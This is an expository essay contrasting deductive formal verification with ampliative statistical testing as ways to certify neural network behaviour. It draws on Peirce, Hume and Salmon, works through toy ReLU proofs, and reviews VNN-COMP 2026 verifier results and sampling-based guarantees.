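# Deductive and ampliative inference in certifying neural network behaviour

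## Two kinds of inference and what it means to certify a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs on example inputs are good enough. No programmer writes its rules, and an engineer can learn very little from the weights of a large network about how it will treat a new input. Anyone who wants to let one control a wind turbine, steer a car or read a medical scan therefore needs another reason to believe it will behave acceptably. A certificate records the proof or sampled evidence for a stated claim about the network, in a form that another party can check.

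Two research traditions produce certificates for neural networks. Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical object and proves that its outputs have some property. Statistical evaluation runs the network on a sample of inputs and infers from the results how it will do on others. Researchers in both traditions use the word "guarantee", but they mean logically different things by it. Philosophers had described this difference long before anyone trained a network.

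### Explicative and ampliative inference

In his April 1878 article *The Probability of Induction*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided all reasoning into two kinds. In explicative reasoning, which he also called analytic or deductive, the conclusion restates some of the facts in the premises in a new arrangement, perhaps one that nobody had noticed. He counted all mathematical demonstration as explicative. In ampliative reasoning (he spelled it "amplifiative"), the conclusion concerns facts that the premises do not include. For example, someone who has watched the tide rise several times concludes that it will rise again, although they have not observed the next tide.

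Peirce's *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, which followed in August, uses a bag of beans as its example. If all the beans in the bag are white and a certain handful came from the bag, it follows deductively that the handful is white. Someone who knows only that the handful came from the bag and is white might instead infer that all the beans in the bag are white. This inference uses the same three statements in a different order, but it is ampliative because its conclusion covers beans that nobody has seen. An inference about chances can still be deductive. If two thirds of the beans in the bag are white, it follows deductively that a bean drawn at random has a two-thirds chance of being white.

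The contrast goes back to Immanuel Kant, who drew it between judgments, not inferences. For Kant, "all bodies are extended" is explicative because extension is already part of the concept of a body, while "all bodies have weight" adds something to the concept. Proops (2005) notes in *Kant's Conception of Analytic Judgment* that this is only one of four ways in which the *Critique of Pure Reason* appears to mark off analytic judgments, though Kant put more weight on it from 1783 onwards. Proops also argues that Kant meant the division to cover only judgments that attach a predicate to a subject. The division between inferences has no such limit. Kant and Peirce disagree less about inference than they seem to. Kant held that mathematical judgments, even 7 + 5 = 12, are synthetic, while Peirce classed mathematical demonstration as explicative. But Kant granted that mathematicians' conclusions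 follow by the law of contradiction, and he located the new content in their starting principles.

*The Problem of Induction*, by the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, gives a sharper test. Salmon called an inference demonstrative when it is necessarily truth-preserving, so that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. Ordinary deductions preserve truth because their conclusions add nothing to the content of the premises. An ampliative inference has a conclusion with content that the premises do not contain, even implicitly. Such an inference could be necessarily truth-preserving only if some truth about the world were necessary and yet not true by meaning alone, which Kant called synthetic a priori. Salmon thought that there are no such truths, but admitted that this is hard to defend adequately. If he was right, an inference is ampliative exactly when its conclusion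 can be false even though all its premises are true, and otherwise it is explicative.

Silva (2023), in *Coherence of Inferences*, rejects this division and argues that every coherent inference is deductive. He also objects that the usual picture treats deductions as empty exercises, when in practice they inform people. A proof about a network with millions of weights can indeed settle a question that no engineer could have answered by inspection. Salmon's account allows for this, since a reformulation can surprise its reader without adding anything to what the premises contain. Peirce conceded that some examples seem to lie on the border between the two kinds of inference, but this does little harm to the distinction in the cases that matter for certification.

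### Valid arguments, true premises and new information

A valid argument can have false premises. For example, someone might argue that every network trained on more than a million images recognises stop signs without error, that a particular network was trained on two million images, and that it therefore recognises stop signs without error. This argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. But it gives no reason to trust the network, because the first premise is false. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to check its premises as well as its steps, and a proof-checking program helps only with the steps.

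A valid argument stays valid when premises are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. An argument is valid if no situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, and extra premises can only rule situations out. Ampliative arguments lack this property. Silva illustrates this with the old belief that all swans are white, which every observation supported until the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Australia in 1697. The earlier observations were correct, but one new premise overturned the conclusion. New information can also undermine a proof, but only by showing that one of its premises was false.

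A team that tests a network, finds no failures and concludes that there are none is reasoning like people who had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans are white. *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* describes the step from "some As are B" to "all As are B" as induction in its narrowest sense. In *A Neglected Argument* (1908), Peirce used the name "crude induction" for arguments that reach a universal conclusion because no well-established counter-instance has turned up. He ranked it the weakest kind of argument, "liable to be demolished in a moment". He had more confidence in sampling to estimate a proportion, arguing in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) that continued sampling keeps correcting errors in the estimate.

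In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, David Hume considered two kinds of argument that might justify the ampliative step and rejected both. A demonstrative argument fails because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can conceive, for example, of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. An argument from experience fails because all such arguments rely on the assumption that the future will conform to the past, which is the point in question. Salmon put the dilemma more briefly and applied it to any ampliative inference. A deductive justification would show that the inference was not ampliative after all, and an inductive justification would be circular. Philosophers have no agreed answer. Hume did not conclude that people should stop learning from experience, and he thought only "a fool or madman"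 would dispute its authority.

### Adding a premise

A standard way to turn an ampliative inference into a deductive one is to add a premise. Salmon imagines an urn from which someone has drawn several black balls, all licorice-flavoured. It does not follow that every black ball in the urn tastes of licorice, since somebody may have dropped in a black marble. The conclusion follows once we add the premise that any two balls of the same colour in this urn have the same flavour.

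The same thing works for a network. Suppose it handled all of 10,000 test inputs acceptably. This doesn't entail anything about the inputs it will receive next month. Now add a premise that the future resembles the sample: if the network handled every test input acceptably, it will handle next month's inputs acceptably too. The argument is now valid, but this makes nobody safer, because anyone who doubted the conclusion will doubt the new premise for the same reasons. The gain is that the assumption is now explicit, so people can ask what supports it.

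A conclusion claimed to be only probable still needs such a premise. In *Lowell Lecture VII* Peirce maintained that the theory of chances gives an inductive conclusion a definite probability only by adding an assumption that makes the reasoning deductive. His 1878 article on probability gives an example. Most treatises of his day taught that a person who has seen the tide rise *m* times may put the probability of another rise at (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten tides. The formula assumes a row of urns, one for each possible proportion of white balls, and treats every urn as equally likely. Peirce observed that one could just as well treat every sequence of white and black draws as equally likely. Past draws would then carry no information about the next one, and the probability of an eleventh rise would be one half. The two calculations use the same ten tides and differ only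 in which alternatives they assume are equally likely, and observing more tides cannot supply that assumption.

We can deduce how often a sampling procedure misleads. Suppose that a third of the balls in an urn are white, and that someone draws four, returning each ball before drawing the next. In 32 cases out of 81, a quarter of the drawn balls will be white, and in 24 cases out of 81, half of them will be. This calculation is explicative because it derives the samples to expect from the known contents of the urn. A tester has to infer unknown contents from a sample. For that inference, Peirce wrote, we know only "the degree of trustworthiness of our proceeding", and not the probability of the conclusion. Modern confidence bounds rest on the same idea. They are limits on an unknown rate, computed by a procedure that errs in at most a stated share of repeated samples.

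Proofs about physical things also rely on premises from experience. Hume noted that geometry helps an engineer find the right dimensions for the parts of a machine, but that the law of motion the engineer applies came from experience and could not have been discovered by abstract reasoning alone. An empirical premise is one that only observation can support, such as a claim about hardware or surroundings. A proof about a network needs no empirical premises if its conclusion concerns only a mathematical function, but it does need them if its conclusion concerns a machine.

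### The network as a function

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a network is a function *f*. It maps each input *x*, a list of numbers such as sensor readings or pixel values, to an output *f*(*x*), another list of numbers. It computes this output layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total *z*. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, *z*), which is zero when *z* is negative and *z* otherwise. Systems that choose outputs partly at random, as many text generators do, also fit this description if we count the random numbers as inputs.

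A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to analyse by hand. Let

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − 2 · max(0, *x* − 1)

and suppose that it controls a wind turbine. The input is the wind speed, measured in multiples of the speed for which the turbine was designed, and the output is the share of full load to put on the generator. For *x* between 0 and 1 the second unit returns zero and *f*(*x*) = *x*. For *x* between 1 and 2 both units are active and *f*(*x*) = 2 − *x*. The load rises with the wind up to the design speed and then falls, reaching zero in a storm at twice that speed.

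A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and the input domain is the set of inputs it covers. One specification for the turbine is that for every *x* from 0 to 2, the load is between 0 and 1. The two cases just worked through prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs in the domain. (Larger networks have far too many cases to work through by hand, so programs called verifiers do this instead.) The proof does not extend to a wind speed of 3, which is outside the domain and gives *f*(3) = 3 − 4 = −1, a load that makes no sense.

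A tighter specification requires that the load never exceed 0.99. The network violates it at *x* = 1, so that input is a counterexample, meaning an input in the domain on which the network violates the specification. All the failures lie between 0.99 and 1.01, which is one hundredth of the domain. How often they occur depends on how the inputs are distributed. The test distribution is the distribution from which the testers draw inputs, and the deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the network meets in use. If the testers draw speeds evenly from 0 to 2, the failure rate is 1 per cent, and 100 tests have about a 37 per cent chance of finding no failure. Peirce did the same calculation in *The Probability of Induction* for an urn with one white ball in a hundred. But if the network is deployed at a site where the wind blows steadily at the design speed, it fails on nearly every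 input.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee for this network could be any of the claims in the table below. The names in the left-hand column are for convenience.

| Claim | Content | For the turbine, with the 0.99 limit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | No input in the domain violates the specification | No wind speed from 0 to 2 gives a load above 0.99 (false) | A single counterexample |
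| Rate claim | Under a stated distribution, the probability of a violation is below a bound | With speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2, the load exceeds 0.99 less than 2 per cent of the time (true) | A true rate at or above the bound |
| Deployment claim | The deployed system will behave acceptably | The turbine runs without damage or danger (depends on far more than *f*) | Unacceptable behaviour in use |

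The universal claim is suited to proof because it concerns a function and a set, which the weights and the specification fully determine. If the claim is true, the failure rate is zero for any distribution that stays inside the domain. A rate claim does not entail the universal claim, as the turbine example shows. A rate claim could also be proved if we could specify both the network and the distribution exactly, as with the evenly spread wind speeds. In practice, we usually have only samples from the distribution, so the inference to the rate is ampliative.

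The turbine's owner cares about the deployment claim, which neither of the other claims entails. To infer it from a universal claim, we must also assume that the controller computes *f*, that the readings stay within the domain and match the actual wind, and that meeting the specification is enough to keep the turbine safe. To infer it from a rate claim, we must also assume that wind speeds in use follow the stated distribution and that the bound is acceptably low. Most of these assumptions are empirical, though whether a bound is low enough is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. Any of them can be false even when the mathematics is correct. For example, suppose the wind gauge ices over in a storm and sticks at 0.9. The network returns a load of 0.9, which satisfies both specifications, and the turbine keeps running in a wind that should have shut it down.

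## The case for proving properties of the network itself

The turbine network was small enough that two cases on paper covered every wind speed from 0 to 2. Formal verification aims to do the same for networks with thousands or millions of weights. A verification problem consists of a network *f*, an input domain *D* and a property *P* that outputs should have. A verifier tries to prove the statement

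for all *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *P*

or, if the statement is false, to find an *x* in *D* that violates it.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) argues that since neural networks are programs, the methods computer scientists use to prove programs correct should also work on networks. Albarghouthi traces those methods to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction and then combined the facts, and proofs about networks follow the same pattern. He could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. Albarghouthi calls full proofs of correctness for such tasks unrealistic. Verifiers instead prove narrower properties, such as that a robot's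 controller never exceeds a speed limit near people, or that a network that describes scenes never places A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. Take an image *x*₀ and a small distance ε. The domain *D* contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most ε, and *P* requires the network to give them all the same class as *x*₀. (This leaves out much of what people want from a classifier.)

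Testing cannot come close to covering such a domain. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or go up or down by one brightness level out of 255, there are up to 3^3072 images to test, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of them, along with the infinitely many points in between.

The proof also holds for any distribution of inputs in the domain, which matters most when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. Albarghouthi mentions a car that misses a lightly vandalized stop sign, and a detector that passes malware after a minor tweak. A tester who measures a failure rate of one in a million learns little about what an attacker can do, because the attacker will search for the inputs that fail. If a proof covers every input the attacker can submit, none of those inputs will cause a failure.

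When a property is false, trying to prove it can produce a counterexample. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on that input, without trusting the verifier. Random testing also finds failures, but a verifier can search for rare ones that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

### Proving a bound on a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, so that *D* is the unit square. It computes *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and returns

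*y* = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1).

The property to prove is that *y* ≤ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of a single number. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so *s* lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(*s*). The other unit receives *s* − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second output from the first gives limits of 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, so *y* lies in [−1, 2]. These limits are correct, but they don't settle the question, because the upper limit is above 1.5. No input can make *y* reach 2, since ReLU(*s*) = 2 only when *s* = 2, and ReLU(*s* − 1) = 0 only when *s* is at most 1. Interval arithmetic includes 2 anyway because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same *s*.

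We can fix this by splitting the problem at *s* = 1 and keeping *s* as a symbol. If *s* ≤ 1, the second unit returns 0, so *y* = *s*, which is at most 1. If *s* ≥ 1, both units are active and *y* = *s* − (*s* − 1) = 1. So *y* ≤ 1 on the whole square, which proves a tighter bound than the property requires.

Splitting without the symbols would not have been enough. For *s* between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts ReLU(*s*) in [1, 2] and ReLU(*s* − 1) in [0, 1], so the upper limit on *y* is still 2. A further cut at *s* = 1.5 lowers the limit to 1.5, but proving *y* ≤ 1.01 this way takes a hundred pieces between 1 and 2. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values produces 2^3072 boxes.

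### Linear bounds, encodings and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation keeps the symbols without splitting. For each unit, the verifier finds one linear function that never exceeds the unit's output and another that never falls below it. A ReLU whose input is never negative passes the input on, so here ReLU(*s*) = *s*. If a ReLU's input *z* can instead range between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) lies on or above the ReLU throughout that range, and any line α*z* with a slope α from 0 to 1 lies on or below it.

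To bound *y* from above, we need a lower bound on the unit that we subtract, and α(*s* − 1) is one. This gives *y* ≤ *s* − α(*s* − 1) = (1 − α)*s* + α. Since *s* is at most 2, *y* ≤ 2 − α. With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5 it is 1.5, which is just enough, and with α = 1 it is 1. Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a good slope without risk of proving something false.

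*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' descriptions of the current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, improves its linear bounds by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction tightens the result. Other tools propagate geometric shapes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, encloses all possible outputs in a zonotope, a many-sided solid that keeps some of the dependence between units that intervals discard.

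Another approach is to give the whole problem to a general-purpose satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic. Here the formula states that *x* lies in *D*, *y* is the network's output for *x*, and *y* violates *P*, so any satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds. For each ReLU with input *z* and output *r*, either *z* ≥ 0 and *r* = *z*, or *z* ≤ 0 and *r* = 0. The solver chooses a case for some of the ReLUs, checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution, and backtracks if they do not. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also records the reason for each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

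A mixed-integer program expresses the choice with an extra variable *a* that must be 0 or 1:

*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *z*, *r* ≤ *ua*, *r* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*).

Setting *a* = 1 forces *r* = *z*, and setting *a* = 0 forces *r* = 0. A solver that maximises *y* in the example under these constraints returns exactly 1. The constraints contain the limits *l* and *u*, so a tool can first tighten those limits with bound propagation, which leaves the solver less to search. α,β-CROWN does this for smaller networks.

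The best-performing tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound:

1. Bound the output over the whole domain. If the bound satisfies *P*, stop.
2. Otherwise split the problem, either by cutting the range of an input or by treating the active and inactive cases of one ReLU separately.
3. Bound each part. Discard the parts whose bounds satisfy *P* and split the others again.

Most tools also search for counterexamples, often by projected gradient descent, which moves an input slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and returns it to *D* whenever it leaves. Once a branch has fixed the case of every ReLU, the network is linear on that branch, and a linear program can determine exactly whether the branch contains a violation. The procedure therefore always ends, but *n* undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^*n* branches.

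A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every property that is true. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, since it could not prove *y* ≤ 1.5. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete if the program computes exactly, but it may take too long to be practical.

### Katz and colleagues on aircraft collision avoidance

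Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete, so the exponential growth is probably unavoidable. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds counterexamples quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

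Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a set of test problems on ideas from the same paper, and they show why. He starts from a logical formula made up of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*" and turns it into a network whose inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One way to build the clause is 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*), which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. Further units reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The finished network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, and solving such formulas is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The theorem is about the worst case, however, and the networks engineers build may be easier to verify.

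Katz and colleagues also gave the field its best-known test case, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 networks to choose turn advisories. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Katz and colleagues stated ten properties. Albarghouthi describes one, that the network should advise a right turn if an intruder approaches from the left.

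The original runs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. Later work by the same researchers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 problems. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. These networks have only five inputs, which makes verification much easier, but they were built for a real purpose, and the properties cover regions of the input space that an engineer can interpret.

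### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In 2026 thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 instances undecided. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool beat six other ranked tools a year earlier, solving 2,575 instances across 16 benchmarks.

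Those totals are not comparable because the 2026 track included harder benchmarks that had previously been optional. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks that appeared in both years.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs and counterexamples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 139 and 47 |
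| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 160 | 127 and 33 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 | 177 | 139 and 38 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 123 | 123 and 0 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 63 | 68 | 62 and 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 43 | 36 | 0 and 36 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 and 0 |

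The best tool improved a lot on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on most other benchmarks. Small differences mean little, since the instances change somewhat from year to year. On an aircraft-maintenance benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN solved all 62 instances in both years, but 39 of the properties were true in 2025 and 45 in 2026. Lower-ranked tools improved more. PyRAT, a French tool that had switched from ordinary processors to a graphics processor, solved 163 of 194 instances on networks for databases and video streaming, up from 40.

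A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 solved instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and describe it as "vibe-coded". The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance on VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, but failed on 77 of the 200 instances for vision transformers with under a thousandth as many parameters. This is partly because of how the instances were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and removed the instances that a basic method could already verify, while some of the VGGNet-16 instances let only a single pixel vary. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Not all of the competition's instances are hard. SuperSimple,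 a deliberately minimal entrant that runs a gradient search and then bound propagation, with no branching, solved 1,551 of the 3,373.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University reported results for a less selective sample. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, all trained to make verification easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. One of the classifiers labelled 83.54 per cent of its test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.04 per cent were both correctly labelled and robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one test image, so a new photograph needs a new proof.

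### Trusting the verifier

When a verifier prints "proved", the user has to believe that it constructed a valid proof. The usual evidence for this is that the software has worked before. Manino points out that verifiers can have bugs like any other program. A deductive guarantee from an unchecked verifier therefore rests partly on ampliative evidence.

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers can check a claimed violation because the tool must supply a counterexample, and they run the network on it. They can't check a claimed proof this way because the tool supplies no evidence for it, so the claim stands unless a competitor finds a counterexample.

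The vision transformer benchmark shows how much this matters. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No other tool refuted any of them, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues repeat their warning that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. It may have proved all 200 properties, or it may have a bug that this benchmark could not reveal.

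SoundnessBench, which again comes from the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks and specifications with counterexamples planted where standard searches are unlikely to find them. Because the designers know these counterexamples exist, they can recognise a false proof even when no tool finds the violation. On the 60 instances used in 2026, Vibecheck produced 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples with no errors. α,β-CROWN produced 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one wrong answer, its only one in the competition. NeuralSAT made eight errors. For now, the organisers only plan to explore scoring against known answers like these.

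Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often a tool reported a false property as proved.

Sometimes the organisers credited contradictory answers. In the stricter of two scorings in 2025, NNV received credit for 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. The total is 219, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as errors. They changed the rules for 2026, but borderline counterexamples still earn points without counting against another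 tool's proof. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, so at least one property again counted both ways. Rounding errors cause these disputes, and they can also make a deployed network behave differently from the verified one.

Some of the answers the competition counts as proofs are not presented as deductive. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the domain, looks for extreme outputs near the samples and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and its successor n2v include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A user who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell such a result from a proof.

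### Proofs that another program can check

Having the verifier output its proof is a better remedy than more testing. For the small network above, the proof could be very short, with a single split at *s* = 1. In the first branch, *y* = *s* and *s* ≤ 1, and adding these gives *y* ≤ 1, which contradicts the supposed violation *y* > 1.5. In the second branch, *y* = *s* − (*s* − 1) = 1, which also contradicts it. In general, Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The verifier may take hours to find the splits and multipliers, but a checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and do the arithmetic.

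Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz built a method on this lemma in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The program that checks the proofs is much smaller than the verifier, and researchers have begun to prove things about it too. Desmartin, Isac, Passmore and colleagues wrote a checker in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and used exact arithmetic to avoid rounding (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023). Tobler, Syeda and Murray instead wrote a program that decides whether each output of a network is robust, and proved the program correct (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, 2025). They also found that earlier, unproved programs for the same job were unsound in ways that an attacker could exploit.

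The organisers of VNN-COMP describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, entrants can claim to have proved a property without providing a certificate, a recorded proof that outsiders can check. Even with a certificate, outsiders must trust the checker, the machine it runs on, and the translation of the network and the specification into constraints.

### Proof length and the distance to language models

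Branch and bound treats a network as a collection of units and works through cases. Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) whether understanding how a network works could make proofs shorter. They used small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to return the largest of a few numbers. They proved a lower limit on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right. This rate claim can be proved because the definition of accuracy fixes the distribution over the inputs.

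Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy exactly, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input. An input of four numbers, each from a list of 64, already has almost 16.8 million combinations. A shorter proof has to use some of the network's structure, for example that it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but the bounds were tighter when a proof used a more faithful account of how the network works. The main obstacle was small, patternless deviations from that account. A short proof has to assume the worst about each deviation, and these worst cases accumulate from one stage of the network to the next. The problem is probably worse for deeper networks,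 which have more stages.

Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross applied the method to another kind of small network in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025). These networks have a single hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran about three times as fast as trying them all, and it established an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. In those cases the structural explanation was accurate enough to support a proof, but the time saved was modest because trying every input is already quick on a problem this small.

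Verifying language models is a long way off. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers on which the best-established tool left over a third of the instances undecided. These ratios understate the gap, since most of the image proofs cover only tiny changes to one picture. Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT group presented *ZonoGPT* in 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models, but no network of that size has appeared in VNN-COMP.

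One possible way around the problem is to verify a small classifier used alongside the large model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark concerns classifiers that could screen messages, such as by detecting users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The specifications cover boxes of such lists, each drawn around the rewordings of one sentence. Although training had targeted these boxes, the two leading tools proved only 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of numbers that need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A successful proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

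## The case for statistical guarantees from sampled behaviour

Nobody has verified a network the size of GPT-3, but anyone who can send it prompts can test it. The tester draws 10,000 inputs, runs the system on each one and counts the unacceptable outputs. A bigger network makes each run slower but doesn't increase the number of inputs needed. The tester doesn't need the weights either, so a hospital can test a model that its developer offers only as an online service. It can test the complete product, including any filters, in the same way.

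Sampling also estimates the failure rate, which is the quantity most users care about. The universal claim that a network never fails is false whether the network fails on one input in a billion or on half of them, but the failure rate distinguishes the two cases. An insurer or a regulator can weigh that rate against the damage a failure would do, or compare it with the rate for a person doing the same job.

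### What kind of guarantee is achievable

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that guaranteeing no failures at all is infeasible in practice for systems such as self-driving cars, and that engineers should aim for a statistical guarantee instead. People who write conventional software start from a specification, and with enough care they can write a program that has some chance of being free of faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this is unlikely for neural networks, which usually lack a specification and whose failures are too easy to find. Nobody can list in advance all the surroundings a car will drive through. The right answer is also sometimes uncertain. If two people label the same image differently, every classifier disagrees with at least one of them, so no classifier can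 have an error rate of zero.

Statistical guarantees bound a network's failure rate under the deployment distribution, which is the probability that the network is wrong on an input drawn from actual use. The safety standard IEC 61508 already uses this quantity, under the name "expected probability of failure on a random demand", so safety engineers know how to use a bound on it.

Not all of these arguments count against proof. The open surroundings of a car make it hard to prove the deployment claim, but they do not make it harder to prove a universal claim. The argument from size has also weakened. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that compute approximate bounds at about 10,000 hidden units. Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, such as VGGNet-16, though only for small changes to an image.

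Researchers who favour verification object that, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) states, good results in Monte Carlo simulation (many random trial runs) are not enough to guarantee safe actions in every scenario. This is correct, but a claim about how often a network fails allows for some failures. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems and better suited to uncertain surroundings, but warns that they may miss rare events and are hard to combine with proofs about ordinary software.

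A statistical guarantee about one component is hard to use in an argument about the whole system. A proof about a braking program might assume that the camera network always reports an obstacle. If the network only does so 999 times in 1,000, the premise is false and the proof establishes nothing about the brakes. Engineers can add up failure rates instead. If the network and the braking program each fail on at most one input in 1,000, then at most two runs in 1,000 contain a failure. But each rate has to hold for the inputs the component receives in the finished system, and someone testing the component alone may have used different inputs.

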